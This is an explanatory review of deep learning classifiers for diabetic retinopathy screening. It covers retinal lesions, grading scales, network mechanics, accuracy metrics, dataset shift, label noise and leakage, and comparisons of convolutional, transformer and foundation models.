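# Deep learning classifiers for diabetic retinopathy: accuracy, dataset shift and whether their explanations match clinical signs

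## The disease, its signs on a photograph, and how a convolutional network grades it

Diabetic retinopathy (DR) is damage that diabetes does to the small blood vessels of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. According to a 2026 overview in Retinal Physician, 589 million people had diabetes in 2024, and about 30% of people with diabetes have DR. The disease usually causes no symptoms at first, so screening programmes photograph the eyes of people who have noticed nothing wrong. They use fundus photographs, which are colour pictures of the back of the eye taken through the pupil. England's programme screens about 2.2 million people a year, and up to three trained graders read each person's images.

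Convolutional neural networks can also read these photographs. A network passes each image through many layers of small filters, which it learns from photographs that people have already graded. Three separate questions apply to any such network: how accurate it is, whether it stays accurate when the camera or the patients change, and whether it relies on the lesions a doctor would point to. The answers all depend on what a photograph of a diabetic eye can show.

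### The signs a grader looks for

The first sign is usually a microaneurysm, a bulge in the weakened wall of a capillary that shows up as a tiny red dot. If the wall breaks or leaks, blood escapes into the retina. In the deeper layers the blood stays confined and forms a dot haemorrhage or, if the spot is larger, a blot haemorrhage. Near the surface it spreads along the nerve fibres into a flame shape.

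Damaged vessels also leak fats and proteins, which form bright, yellowish, irregular deposits called hard exudates. Cotton-wool spots, labelled soft exudates in some datasets, are paler and have blurred edges. They appear where the nerve fibre layer has lost its blood supply.

Later, veins narrow and widen along their length like a string of beads, which graders call venous beading. Small irregular vessels called intraretinal microvascular abnormalities (IRMA) also appear within the retina. According to the American Academy of Ophthalmology (AAO), these two signs best predict who will progress to the proliferative stage. At that stage, new vessels grow on the optic disc or elsewhere and can bleed into the gel that fills the eye. The accompanying scar tissue can pull the retina loose.

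### Telling a microaneurysm from a dot haemorrhage

Microaneurysms and dot haemorrhages are both small, round and red on a colour photograph, and ophthalmologists cannot reliably tell them apart. They differ in whether the blood is still inside the vessel, as in a microaneurysm, or has left it.

Fluorescein angiography can distinguish microaneurysms from haemorrhages. A doctor injects a dye into a vein, and the dye fills the microaneurysm and makes it glow, while the haemorrhage stays dark. The dye can cause nausea, vomiting and shock, which rules it out for frequent screening, according to *Role of Microaneurysms in the Pathogenesis and Therapy of Diabetic Macular Edema*. Optical coherence tomography (OCT) angiography, which maps blood flow without dye, can also distinguish them. In one patient in *High-resolution imaging of diabetic retinopathy lesions using an adaptive optics retinal camera*,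 it identified the single microaneurysm in a group of similar red dots.

Graders who have only the photograph use conventions to decide whether a red dot is a microaneurysm or a haemorrhage. In the Early Treatment Diabetic Retinopathy Study (ETDRS), a US trial whose grading rules became the research standard, a red spot with sharp margins counts as a microaneurysm if it is up to 125 micrometres (µm) across, and a larger one with irregular margins counts as a haemorrhage, according to Eyes On Eyecare's summary. Under the University of Iowa's *The COMS Grading Scheme*, from a trial on eye melanoma, graders usually record red dots as haemorrhages. Graders mislabel some dots under either convention.

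Networks also have trouble telling microaneurysms from small haemorrhages. Alghamdi, Alsolami and Saleh (2026), in *Per-Lesion Mask-Supervised Attention for Multi-Label Diabetic Retinopathy Lesion Detection*, trained a network to report each lesion type separately. In one public collection, DDR, 101 test photographs had no marked microaneurysm, but 100 of them had haemorrhages, including 2,322 spots no larger than most microaneurysms. These spots had nearly the same median diameter as microaneurysms (4.5 pixels against 5.0) and the same contrast with the surrounding retina. The network gave photographs with microaneurysms an average microaneurysm probability of 0.857, and photographs with only haemorrhages 0.807. The small difference is hard to attribute to a flaw in the network, because ranking the photographs by the number of small red spots in the experts' markings separated the two groups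 no better than chance.

Colour photographs also miss most microaneurysms. In a recent study that Alghamdi and colleagues cite, the photographs showed only 4.12% of the microaneurysms visible on angiography. A human grade is the best standard available for judging a classifier on photographs, but it covers only the signs visible in the photograph, not all those present in the eye.

### From lesions to a grade

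*Classification of diabetic retinopathy* (Yang, Tan and colleagues, 2022) describes the full ETDRS system, in which a grader scores 21 lesions in each of seven photographic fields and a computer program converts the scores into one of 14 levels. Few practising doctors use this system, so 31 specialists from 16 countries agreed on a shorter one, the International Clinical Diabetic Retinopathy (ICDR) scale, published in *Proposed international clinical diabetic retinopathy and diabetic macular edema disease severity scales* (2003). Several of the large public image collections use its five steps as labels.

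| Grade | Name | Lesions that put an eye in this grade | ETDRS levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No apparent retinopathy | None | 10 |
| 1 | Mild non-proliferative | Microaneurysms only | 20 |
| 2 | Moderate non-proliferative | More than microaneurysms (haemorrhages, hard exudates, cotton-wool spots), but less than grade 3 | 35, 43, 47 |
| 3 | Severe non-proliferative | Any of: more than 20 haemorrhages in each of the four quadrants; definite venous beading in at least two; prominent IRMA in at least one | 53 |
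| 4 | Proliferative | New vessels, or bleeding in front of the retina or into the gel | 60 to 85 |

An eye with six microaneurysms and no other signs is grade 1. Adding one hard exudate makes it grade 2. It is still grade 2 with fifteen haemorrhages in every quadrant, but becomes grade 3 once every quadrant has more than twenty. Doctors remember the grade 3 criteria as the "4-2-1 rule", after the number of quadrants in which each sign must appear. A single tuft of new vessels makes an eye grade 4, whatever else is present.

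Read literally, the ICDR scale can make the difference between grade 1 and grade 2 depend on whether one red dot is a microaneurysm or a haemorrhage. Alghamdi and colleagues cite a survey of ophthalmologists which concluded that grading does not require this distinction. That is true of England's scale, because the *Features-based grading outcomes guidance* gives any microaneurysm or any haemorrhage the same grade, R1. It is less clearly true of the ICDR scale, which graders have adapted. In an Oslo study, *Comparison of Validity and Reliability of Manual Consensus Grading vs. Automated AI*, the mild grade included dot haemorrhages. The table in Cleland (2023), *Comparing the International Clinical Diabetic Retinopathy (ICDR) severity scale*, lists them under moderate, so two careful teams could give the same photograph different labels.

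Grade 2 is also very broad. It covers three ETDRS levels, across which the one-year risk of progressing to proliferative disease rises from 6.2% to 11.3% to 20.7%, according to England's grading definitions, *NHS Diabetic Eye Screening Programme*. A network trained on ICDR grades cannot learn that difference from its labels.

The ICDR scale describes what a doctor finds when examining the retina through a dilated pupil, but a photograph shows only part of the retina. According to the reading protocol of CHS (1995), a US study of heart disease, a 45-degree photograph centred between the optic disc and the macula covers both, along with much of the large vessels on the temple side and about two disc diameters of retina on the nose side. Even the seven ETDRS fields together cover only about 30% of the retina. Graders and networks apply the four-quadrant rule to the part shown.

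### Referable disease and macular oedema

A screening programme rarely needs all five grades, because it has to decide who should see a specialist. DR severe enough to need a specialist is called referable. Most studies define this as moderate disease or worse, and often include disease of the macula, the central part of the retina that gives sharp vision. A September 2026 study from Liberia, *Real-world validation of an AI-based non-mydriatic fundus camera*, followed the usual rule for retinopathy and counted grades 2, 3 and 4 as referable.

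Screening programmes and studies define referable disease differently, so a figure for "referable DR" means little unless one knows which rule was used. England sends higher-risk pre-proliferative disease, active proliferative disease and referable macular disease to hospital, but keeps lower-risk pre-proliferative disease under photographic surveillance. The US guideline by Flaxel, Adelman and colleagues (2019), *Diabetic Retinopathy Preferred Practice Pattern®*, required referral for any retinopathy. For their training labels, delaPava, Rodríguez and colleagues (2021), in *A Deep Learning Model for Classification of Diabetic Retinopathy*, counted a photograph as referable if it showed any lesion. Under that rule, 893 of their 1,689 test photographs were referable, while only 377 counted as positive for DR.

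Diabetic macular oedema is a thickening of the retina at the macula, caused by leaking fluid. It can occur at any stage of DR. Doctors diagnose it by looking for the thickening with stereoscopic photographs, a slit lamp or OCT, a scan that shows the retina in cross-section. An ordinary fundus photograph doesn't show depth, so graders use hard exudates within one disc diameter (the width of the optic disc) of the fovea, the centre of the macula, as a proxy.

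England's rules add a large group of exudates anywhere in the macula. They also add any microaneurysm or haemorrhage within one disc diameter of the fovea, but only if the patient's best vision is 6/12 or worse. A network that receives only the photograph cannot apply this last rule because it does not have the patient's eye test result.

### One photograph through a network

The largest photographs in the Messidor-2 collection are 2,304 by 1,536 pixels and show a 45-degree field of view. The retina fills a disc in the middle and the rest is black. Software finds the disc by its brightness, cuts away the border, shrinks what remains to a fixed square and then rescales the colour values to a standard range. delaPava and colleagues used squares of 512 by 512 pixels, and Alghamdi and colleagues used 1024 by 1024.

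The first layer of the network contains a few dozen filters. A typical filter is a grid of three by three pixels over the three colour channels, which makes 27 weights. The network places the filter at every position in the image, multiplies each weight by the value beneath it, adds up the products and a constant, and replaces any negative result with zero:

a_k(i, j) = max(0, b_k + Σ w_k(c, u, v) · x_c(i+u, j+v))

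Here x is the image, c runs over the colours, u and v run over the positions within the filter, w_k and b_k are the weights and constant of filter k, and a_k(i, j) is its output at position (i, j). A unit is a filter together with its map of outputs. A unit in the first layer might respond to a dark spot on a brighter background. Filters in the next layer take these maps as input instead of the colours, so their units respond to combinations, such as a dark spot with no vessel running through it.

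Between layers the network shrinks the maps, for example by keeping only the largest value in each two-by-two block. This is pooling. Five halvings reduce a 1024-pixel image to a 32-by-32 grid, in which each cell stands for a block of 32 by 32 pixels. The convolutional part of the network that Alghamdi and colleagues built ends in such a grid, with 448 units. (Theirs then passes the grid to a Transformer, a different kind of network, which an ordinary classifier lacks.)

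An ordinary classifier averages each unit's map into a single number g_k. It then takes a weighted sum of these numbers and squeezes it into the range from 0 to 1:

s = 1 / (1 + exp(−(c + Σ v_k · g_k)))

Training also sets the v_k and c. A network that outputs five grades computes five such sums and turns them into five probabilities. For a yes-or-no decision, the developers choose an operating threshold, and the program labels a photograph positive if its score is above that threshold. A patient whose photograph scores s = 0.37 sees a specialist if the threshold is 0.3 but goes home if it is 0.5.

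When the network averages a unit's activations over a 32-by-32 grid, a lone microaneurysm that activates the unit in one cell adds only 1/1024 of that activation to the average, so the unit must respond very strongly to make a difference. Averaging also discards position, so the score alone doesn't show where in the retina the evidence was.

### Training on grades alone

Training starts with weights that are either random or copied from a network trained on everyday photographs. The developers run graded photographs through the network and measure how wrong it is, usually with the cross-entropy loss, −ln(p), where p is the probability the network gave to the correct grade. For a photograph graded moderate, the loss is 1.61 if the network gave "moderate" a probability of 0.2, and 0.22 if it gave 0.8. The training program computes how a small change in each weight would alter the loss, then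 adjusts each weight slightly to lower the loss. Alghamdi and colleagues made 12 passes over 12,703 photographs in the grading stage of their training. Because healthy eyes far outnumber severe cases, they gave the rarer grades more influence on training.

In this kind of training, the network receives each photograph with a single grade from 0 to 4 and no lesions marked, because outlining every microaneurysm by hand takes far longer than writing down a grade. Alghamdi and colleagues list four public collections with outlines, each containing between 81 and 1,842 outlined photographs, while two collections together contain 15,429 graded photographs.

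The loss contains no term for lesions, so a network can lower it by detecting haemorrhages or anything else that correlates with a high grade.

### Measures of accuracy

Sensitivity is the share of diseased cases that the classifier flags, and specificity is the share of disease-free cases that it does not flag. Lowering the threshold can only raise sensitivity and lower specificity, or leave them unchanged, so a reader can judge little about the classifier from either figure alone.

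The AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) doesn't require choosing a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen diseased case scores higher than a randomly chosen case without the disease, counting ties as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The AUC depends heavily on which negative cases are in the test set. For example, the microaneurysm detector of Alghamdi and colleagues had an AUC of 0.96 against healthy eyes in one collection and 0.58 against eyes with haemorrhages in another.

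For the five-step scale, researchers use quadratic weighted kappa, which penalises a mistake by the square of its distance:

κ = 1 − (Σ w_ij · O_ij) / (Σ w_ij · E_ij), with w_ij = (i − j)² / 16

O_ij is the number of photographs with human grade i and network grade j, and E_ij is the number expected if the human and network grades were unrelated but the total for each grade stayed the same. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

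A classifier can have a high quadratic weighted kappa even if it misses every case of mild disease. Suppose that of 1,000 photographs, 700 are healthy, 100 show mild disease, 130 moderate, 40 severe and 30 proliferative. A classifier that calls all the mild cases healthy and grades the rest correctly has a kappa of 0.955, but its sensitivity for mild disease is zero.

A patient with a positive result wants to know something else: how likely is it that I have the disease? That is the positive predictive value (PPV). The negative predictive value (NPV) is the chance that a patient with a negative result is free of it. Both depend on prevalence p, the share of people tested who have the disease. With sensitivity Se and specificity Sp:

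PPV = (Se · p) / (Se · p + (1 − Sp) · (1 − p))

NPV = (Sp · (1 − p)) / (Sp · (1 − p) + (1 − Se) · p)

Retinal Physician reports that a classifier reached a sensitivity of 87.2% and a specificity of 90.7% for more-than-mild DR in a 2018 trial in US primary care, and that 12.2% of the people screened in England have referable DR. Combining these figures gives only an illustration, because the two definitions of disease differ somewhat. Among 1,000 people, 122 would have the disease, and the classifier would flag 106 of them, along with 82 of the 878 who do not have it. The PPV would be 57% and the NPV 98%. In a clinic where only 3% have referable disease, the same classifier would have a PPV of 22%, so most of its positive results would be false.

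### How many pixels a microaneurysm covers

Shrinking the photograph reduces computation but loses detail, and the loss can be estimated from the eye's geometry. The optical centre of a typical eye lies about 17 mm in front of the retina, so one degree of view covers about 17 × π/180 = 0.30 mm of retina. A tightly cropped 45-degree photograph therefore shows about 13.4 mm of retina across its width.

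The ETDRS sets an upper limit of 125 µm on the size of a microaneurysm. Microaneurysms on OCT scans measure more than 30 µm, according to *Multimodal imaging features of non-proliferative and proliferative diabetic retinopathy*. Alghamdi and colleagues measured a median size of 5 pixels in DDR photographs 1024 pixels across, which is about 65 µm if the photographs span 45 degrees.

| Image width | Retina per pixel | 30 µm lesion: diameter (area) | 65 µm lesion: diameter (area) | 125 µm lesion: diameter (area) |
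|---|---|---|---|---|
| 299 pixels | 45 µm | 0.7 (0.4) | 1.5 (1.7) | 2.8 (6) |
| 512 pixels | 26 µm | 1.2 (1.0) | 2.5 (5) | 4.8 (18) |
| 1024 pixels | 13 µm | 2.3 (4) | 5.0 (20) | 9.6 (72) |

*Diameters in pixels, areas in square pixels.*

At 299 pixels, a typical microaneurysm covers fewer than two pixels. The smallest cover about a third of a pixel and keep roughly a third of their contrast, because shrinking averages neighbouring pixels. Skipping the crop makes the retina smaller still. If the retina fills the height of a 2,304-by-1,536 photograph, shrinking the whole frame to 512 pixels across leaves the retina only 341 pixels wide.

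A small input image mainly affects the grading of mild DR, which is defined by microaneurysms alone. Blot haemorrhages, exudates and new vessels are larger, so a network with a small input can do well on referable disease and still be poor at telling mild disease from none. However, an eye with microaneurysms often has several (a median of 8.5 marked spots per positive photograph in DDR), and the network needs to find only one of them.

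The evidence is consistent with this but doesn't prove it. Working at 512 pixels, delaPava and colleagues reached an AUC of 0.81 for microaneurysms and 0.93 for haemorrhages, and they too suggest size as the reason. Jang, Girard and Thiery, in *Explainable Diabetic Retinopathy Classification Based on Neural-Symbolic Learning*, list results from a public challenge in which an entry had to get both the DR grade and the macular oedema grade right. Entries with 224-pixel inputs scored between 41% and 48%, one with 512 pixels 51%, one with 640 pixels 55% and one with 896 pixels 63%. Their own method, at 1024 pixels, scored 60%. The networks and training data also differed, so we can't attribute the whole gap to input size. *Automated diabetic retinopathy grading and screening using deep learning*, published in June 2026, still used photographs already reduced to 224 by 224 pixels, at which a 65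 µm microaneurysm is about one pixel wide.

### Dataset shift, shortcuts and two ways to judge an explanation

Dataset shift is any difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. The images may differ because clinics use different cameras. The mix of patients may differ, which changes the predictive values even if sensitivity and specificity stay the same. The labels may also follow different grading rules. *Comprehensive Review of Open-Source Fundus Image Databases for Diabetic Retinopathy Diagnosis* describes the Messidor collection's own lesion-counting rule, under which an eye with ten microaneurysms and no other lesion is grade 2. The same eye is grade 1 on the ICDR scale. A network trained on labels that follow one rule will appear to make mistakes when tested on labels that follow the other.

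A shortcut is a cue that predicts the label in the training data without being a sign of the disease. Suppose a hospital that treats severe cases has a camera with a yellowish cast, while community clinics use a different camera. Yellow then predicts severe disease, and training on grades alone will reward a network for using it. Test photographs from the same places will not expose the problem, because the same correlation holds there. It becomes visible when the dataset shifts and yellow no longer predicts severe disease. Image processing can also create shortcuts. Alghamdi and colleagues found that their contrast enhancement slightly brightened the black corners of the photographs, so they blacked out the corners again to keep the network from picking up a false signal there.

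One way to look for shortcuts is to check which parts of the photograph the network's score depended on. Researchers usually do this with a saliency map, or heatmap, which estimates how much each pixel or region contributed to the output. They judge these maps by faithfulness and plausibility, which are easy to confuse. Faithfulness is how well the map reflects what the network computes, and researchers test it by altering the highlighted regions and measuring how much the score changes. Plausibility is how well the map agrees with what a clinician would point to, and researchers test it by comparing the map with lesions that experts have marked.

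A heatmap can be plausible without being faithful, and the reverse. If a network grades by the yellow cast of a photograph but its heatmap highlights a haemorrhage, the map is plausible but wrong, and a doctor who trusts it will trust the network for a bad reason. A faithful heatmap that highlights the black border will look absurd to any doctor, but it shows the developers what they need to fix.

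## Accuracy on public image collections

Most published accuracy figures for DR classifiers come from a few public collections of graded retinal photographs. Researchers train a network on one part of a collection and test it on the rest, or on a second collection. This is cheap and easy to repeat. But the score also depends on who graded the photographs, which ones the researchers excluded and how they split the rest for training and testing. These choices can affect the score more than changing the network does.

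### The main collections

Kaggle EyePACS is the largest and most popular public collection. The competition website Kaggle published it in 2015, with photographs from EyePACS, a US screening network whose clinics use several makes of camera. Chopra, Sparrenberg and colleagues (2025) surveyed more than 50 studies in *From Retinal Pixels to Patients*, and over 30 of those studies included results on this collection. APTOS 2019 comes from a later Kaggle competition, with photographs from India. Researchers usually use Messidor-2, from three French hospitals, to test a network on photographs from a different source than its training data.

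Li, Gao and colleagues assembled the Chinese collection DDR because they attributed classifiers' poor performance in clinics to the existing public collections (*Diagnostic assessment of deep learning algorithms for diabetic retinopathy screening*, 2019). Its photographs come from 147 hospitals (Bragança, Caliari and colleagues, *Toward Reliable Diabetic Retinopathy Screening*, 2026). The two newest collections, BRSET (Nakayama, Restrepo and colleagues, *BRSET*, 2024) and mBRSET, are Brazilian. The mBRSET photographs were taken with a low-cost mobile camera.

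For four of the collections, the last column below uses counts from *A ResNet is All You Need?* (Castilla, Martínez and colleagues, 2022), which treats moderate or worse retinopathy as referable.

| Collection | Photographs | Origin and cameras | Grading | Share with disease |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaggle EyePACS | 88,702 | US screening clinics, several cameras | One grade per photograph | 19% referable |
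| Messidor-2 | 1,748 (874 patients) | Three French hospitals, one Topcon model | Several rival sets of grades | 15% or 26% referable, depending on the set |
| APTOS 2019 | 3,662 with public grades | India | Five-step grades | 41% referable |
| DDR | 13,673 (9,598 patients) | 147 Chinese hospitals | Team of seven graders | 45% referable |
| BRSET | 16,266 (8,524 patients) | Three São Paulo eye centres, Canon and Nikon | One retina specialist | 6.4% with any DR |
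| mBRSET | 5,164 | Brazil, mobile camera | Five-step grades | |

Diabetic retinopathy (DR) is far more common in APTOS and DDR than in a screening programme. It is less common in BRSET, because most of the patients do not have diabetes. *Automated machine learning model for fundus image classification by health-care professionals with no coding experience* used only BRSET's 2,693 photographs of people with diabetes, to make the dataset comparable with Messidor-2. BRSET's mix of grades is also unusual. Among the photographs from people with diabetes, Nakayama and colleagues count 242 with proliferative disease and only 107 with mild disease, which is too few for a network to learn much about mild DR.

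### A famous result and an attempt to reproduce it

The best-known benchmark result comes from *Development and Validation of a Deep Learning Algorithm for Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy* (Gulshan, Peng and colleagues, 2016). The team, most of them at Google, developed a classifier on 128,175 photographs from EyePACS and three Indian eye hospitals. A panel of 54 US ophthalmologists and final-year trainees graded each photograph three to seven times, and assessed 118,419 of them for both retinopathy and macular oedema. The team trained ten copies of Inception-v3, a convolutional network, and averaged their outputs.

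The network was tested on Messidor-2 and on EyePACS-1, a set of 9,963 photographs from EyePACS clinics, none of which were used to train it. Seven ophthalmologists graded every photograph in Messidor-2 and eight did so for EyePACS-1, with the majority decision as the reference standard. A photograph counted as referable if it showed moderate or worse DR, or hard exudates near the centre of the macula. The AUC was 0.991 on EyePACS-1 and 0.990 on Messidor-2.

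Gulshan and colleagues used the development photographs to set two operating thresholds. They chose the first to target a specificity of about 98%, matching the ophthalmologists, and the second to target a sensitivity of 97%, because a screening test should miss few patients.

The original study's code and training photographs were not released, so Voets, Møllersen and Bongo (2019), in *Reproduction study using public data*, rebuilt the method from its description. They again used ten copies of the same architecture, and trained and tuned them on 57,146 photographs from Kaggle EyePACS. They tested them on another 8,790 photographs from that collection and on Messidor-2.

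| Test | Gulshan and colleagues | Voets and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| **EyePACS** (different photographs in the two studies) | | |
| AUC | 0.991 | 0.951 |
| High-sensitivity threshold: sensitivity / specificity | 97.5% / 93.4% | 90.6% / 84.7% |
| High-specificity threshold: sensitivity / specificity | 90.3% / 98.1% | 83.6% / 92.0% |
| **Messidor-2** | | |
| AUC | 0.990 | 0.853 |
| High-sensitivity threshold: sensitivity / specificity | 96.1% / 93.9% | 81.8% / 71.2% |
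| High-specificity threshold: sensitivity / specificity | 87.0% / 98.5% | 68.7% / 88.5% |

On Messidor-2, at the high-sensitivity threshold, the rebuilt classifier missed more disease than the original and wrongly flagged 28.8% of non-referable photographs, compared with 6.1% for the original.

### Why the scores fell

Voets and colleagues discuss several possible causes, some of which the Google team suggested in private correspondence. They could properly test only one, the presence of ungradable photographs. One of the three researchers, who is not an ophthalmologist, judged the quality of every photograph and found 19.9% of the Kaggle collection too poor to grade. Training without those photographs did not improve the classifier.

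Voets and colleagues could partly test whether the gap came from hyperparameters, the settings such as learning rate that developers choose before training. The Google team published its settings only after the reproduction had begun. Retraining with these settings improved the results considerably over the first attempt, but the gap remained. Hyperparameters could still be the cause, because settings that suit one set of photographs may not suit another.

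The study could not test the effect of single grades because Kaggle supplies only one grade per photograph. It also could not test the labels for Messidor-2. The public version it used gives each patient one grade, that of the worse eye, and applies an extra rule about microaneurysms near the macula. If a patient has moderate DR in the left eye and none in the right, a network that correctly classifies the right eye as free of DR is marked wrong.

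The team that rebuilt the classifier also could not test whether it had overfitted to the cameras and patients of a single collection, because that requires training photographs from a second source. The Google team considered such overfitting the most important reason the rebuilt classifier did worse on Messidor-2 than on EyePACS, and had seen a similar effect change the AUC by 10% in its own experiments.

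Two other explanations look weaker. Shrinking the photographs to 299 pixels probably hides lesions, as Voets and colleagues suspect, but Gulshan and colleagues shrank theirs to the same size. The smaller training set probably didn't matter much either, because performance in the original study levelled off at around 60,000 photographs.

Castilla and colleagues later trained ResNet-18, a small, standard convolutional network, on 39,592 photographs from five public collections, at 512 pixels. On Messidor-2, with a separate grade for each photograph, its AUC was 0.973. Public data can therefore support a high score on Messidor-2, but the labels, the variety of training photographs and the resolution all changed together, so how much each contributed is unknown. On Kaggle EyePACS the AUC was 0.951, the same as Voets and colleagues had obtained. Sharper images and more varied training photographs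 brought no gain on that collection, which suggests that its own grades limit the score.

### How disagreement over grades changes a score

In EyePACS-1, Gulshan and colleagues found that two ophthalmologists agreed on whether a photograph showed referable disease 95.9% of the time. This figure is high partly because most of the photographs are healthy and easy to grade. On photographs that the majority called referable, an average of 77.7% of the graders agreed, and all eight agreed on 19.6% of these photographs. On the others, average agreement was 97.4%.

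At these rates, a single grader's errors can make a classifier look less accurate than it is. If 80 of 1,000 photographs are truly referable, the grader catches 62 of them, misses 18 and wrongly flags 24 others, so 86 photographs are labelled "referable". A perfect classifier tested against those labels flags only 62 of the 86, for a measured sensitivity of 72%. The 18 cases that the grader missed count as false alarms, which lowers its measured specificity to 98%. If the grader's mistakes are random, the perfect classifier's measured AUC is 0.85.

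Graders err mostly on borderline photographs, to which a good network also gives middling scores, so their errors lower the measured AUC less than random errors would. Voets and colleagues measured an AUC of 0.951 against single grades, well above 0.85. Still, no classifier can reach an AUC near 1 against labels like these unless it has learned to reproduce the grader's errors.

Gulshan and colleagues kept one trained network fixed and reduced the number of grades per photograph in the test set from an average of 4.5 to one. The network's measured specificity at 97% sensitivity fell by 36%, though Voets and colleagues caution that overfitting may account for part of that drop. Adding grades to the training photographs brought no gain. A developer with a limited budget for ophthalmologists would therefore do better to spend it on grading the test photographs.

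Labels for the Messidor-2 photographs differ widely between studies. The majority decisions that Gulshan and colleagues collected classify 254 of 1,745 photographs as referable, compared with 457 of 1,744 in the grades that Castilla and colleagues used, even though the Castilla definition excludes macular disease. Castilla and colleagues compare their AUC of 0.973 on Messidor-2 with the 0.990 of Gulshan and colleagues and the 0.853 of Voets and colleagues. Each AUC was measured against a different set of labels, so the ranking is weak evidence of which network is more accurate.

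### Leakage between training and test photographs

Most people in these collections have a photograph of each eye. The two photographs share the person's pigmentation, the camera and often the grade. If one is in the training set and the other is in the test set, a network can score higher by recognising the patient. This is a form of data leakage, in which information about the test cases reaches the network during training. It happens often when researchers split a collection by individual photograph. If they put 70% of the photographs in the training set, about 70% of the test photographs will have the same person's other eye in the training set.

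Nakayama and colleagues split BRSET by label, not by patient. Their convolutional network, ConvNeXt V2, had an AUC of 0.97 for telling any DR from none. In the master's thesis *Evaluating Deep Learning for Clinical Decision-Making*, Jespersen (2025) re-ran the work with each patient's photographs kept together, and the AUC fell to 0.93. Some of that drop may come from other small differences between the two runs. But even if leakage between photographs of the same patient explains only half of the drop, that half is as large as many improvements that papers report for a new architecture.

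Duplicate photographs shared between the training and test sets inflate measured accuracy, because the network was trained on the exact picture and its grade. Nakayama and colleagues checked BRSET for duplicates and reported none.

The accuracies reported on APTOS are the most suspicious. Among the results Chopra and colleagues collected, several studies report a five-grade accuracy between 82% and 86% on this dataset, while others report 97% or 98%. One method with an accuracy near 98% on APTOS reached only about 80% on DDR. Chopra and colleagues suspect leakage or the imbalance between grades. Architecture is an unlikely explanation because the networks in these studies are so similar.

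Researchers must also choose whether to count photographs or patients. Screening programmes refer people, and disease in one eye can be enough for a referral. When Castilla and colleagues used the higher score of each patient's two eyes, sensitivity on Kaggle EyePACS rose from 73.2% to 77.3% and specificity fell from 97.9% to 96.9%. Both ways of counting are valid, but per-patient and per-photograph figures are not comparable.

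### Leaving out the poor photographs

The AUC of 0.991 on EyePACS-1 covers only the 8,788 photographs that ophthalmologists considered fully gradable, and excludes the other 1,158 (12% of those eligible). When a photograph is poor, a clinic usually refers the patient or takes another. When Gulshan and colleagues included the poor photographs and counted them as needing referral, the AUC fell to 0.974. At the high-sensitivity threshold, sensitivity stayed about the same at 96.7%, but specificity fell from 93.4% to 84.0%.

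Messidor-2 hides this problem altogether, because only three of its 1,748 photographs were ungradable.

How much poor photographs affect the average score depends on how many there are. Using one published set of quality labels for Kaggle EyePACS, Castilla and colleagues measured an AUC of 0.848 on bad photographs, 0.948 on good ones and 0.951 on the whole test set. The classifier does worse on poor photographs, but they don't seem to explain why scores on this collection stay near 0.95, since the AUC was no higher on good photographs than on the whole set.

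### High accuracy with no detection of mild disease

Of the 8,788 gradable photographs in EyePACS-1, 7,252 show no diabetic retinopathy, 842 show mild disease, 545 moderate, 54 severe and 95 proliferative, so a program that labels every photograph as disease-free would be 82.5% accurate.

Two hypothetical classifiers both grade every moderate, severe and proliferative eye correctly. Classifier A grades all the mild eyes as healthy. Classifier B identifies half of the mild eyes but grades 6% of the healthy eyes as mild.

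| | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Mild eyes found | 0 of 842 | 421 of 842 |
| Healthy eyes called mild | 0 | 435 |
| Accuracy | 90.4% | 90.3% |
| Average of the five per-grade sensitivities | 80.0% | 88.8% |

The classifier that never detects mild disease has the higher accuracy, because healthy eyes are so numerous that the other classifier's small error rate on them outweighs its 421 correct detections of mild disease. Averaging sensitivity across the grades reverses the ranking, because it gives mild disease the same weight as no disease.

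Both classifiers would score perfectly on a benchmark for referable disease, because it counts both mild and healthy eyes as negatives. The 2016 AUC of 0.99 comes from this type of benchmark, so it does not measure whether the network can tell a retina with a few microaneurysms from a healthy one. That may be acceptable for a programme that sends mild cases home for a year anyway, but the result does not support a claim that the network detects DR at its first sign.

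### Convolutional networks, transformers and retinal foundation models

Since 2016, developers have tried two main alternatives to the ordinary convolutional network. A vision transformer divides the photograph into square patches and lets each patch draw on information from any other patch. A foundation model is a large network trained first on a huge number of unlabelled images, then adapted to a task with a smaller set of graded images. The best-known one for the eye is RETFound (2023), a transformer. Its developers trained it to fill in large hidden parts of about 900,000 fundus photographs and 700,000 OCT scans.

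Isztl, Spitznagel and colleagues (2025), in *When Do Domain-Specific Foundation Models Justify Their Cost?*, trained 12 set-ups for five-grade DR on the same pool of 143,669 photographs with largely the same procedure, which makes theirs one of the fairest comparisons. Four of the best appear below. Each grade has an F1 score, which combines the share of that grade's cases found and the share of calls for that grade that are right. Macro F1 is the average of these scores.

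| Network | First trained on | Parameters | Accuracy | AUC | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RETFound, DINOv2 version (transformer) | Retinal images | 303 million | 71.2% | 0.932 | 0.700 |
| SwinV2-tiny (transformer) | Everyday photographs | 27.6 million | 69.6% | 0.920 | 0.702 |
| ConvNeXtV2-tiny (convolutional) | Everyday photographs | 28.6 million | 67.5% | 0.918 | 0.674 |
| Swin-tiny (transformer) | Everyday photographs | 28.3 million | 67.2% | 0.919 | 0.683 |

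RETFound has the highest accuracy and AUC, but a transformer one-eleventh its size is within two points and has a slightly higher macro F1. The convolutional network is about four points behind RETFound in accuracy and level with Swin-tiny. Pretraining, meaning any earlier training on other images, makes a much larger difference than these gaps. Pretrained networks averaged 67.1%, and those that started from random weights averaged 48.7%.

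The exact ranking of the networks is not very reliable. Isztl and colleagues report each network's highest accuracy at any point in training, and they chose that point using the same photographs on which they measured accuracy, which inflates every network's result. They also report no repeat runs, which would show how much the results vary by chance.

Retinal pretraining helps most when graded photographs are scarce. *Are Traditional Deep Learning Model Approaches as Effective as a Retinal-Specific Foundation Model* (Yew, Lei and colleagues, 2025) compares RETFound with three networks pretrained on everyday photographs, all adapted to the APTOS grades. With the full training set, all four performed about equally well. With 500 photographs or fewer, RETFound beat ResNet50 (a convolutional network) and ViT-base (a plain transformer), but not SwinV2. Training RETFound on a comparable task took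 12.3 GB of graphics memory, against 2.3 GB for ResNet50.

Yew and colleagues also mention that RETFound's pretraining images included Kaggle EyePACS. Pretraining did not use their grades, but any test drawn from that collection may include photographs already used in pretraining.

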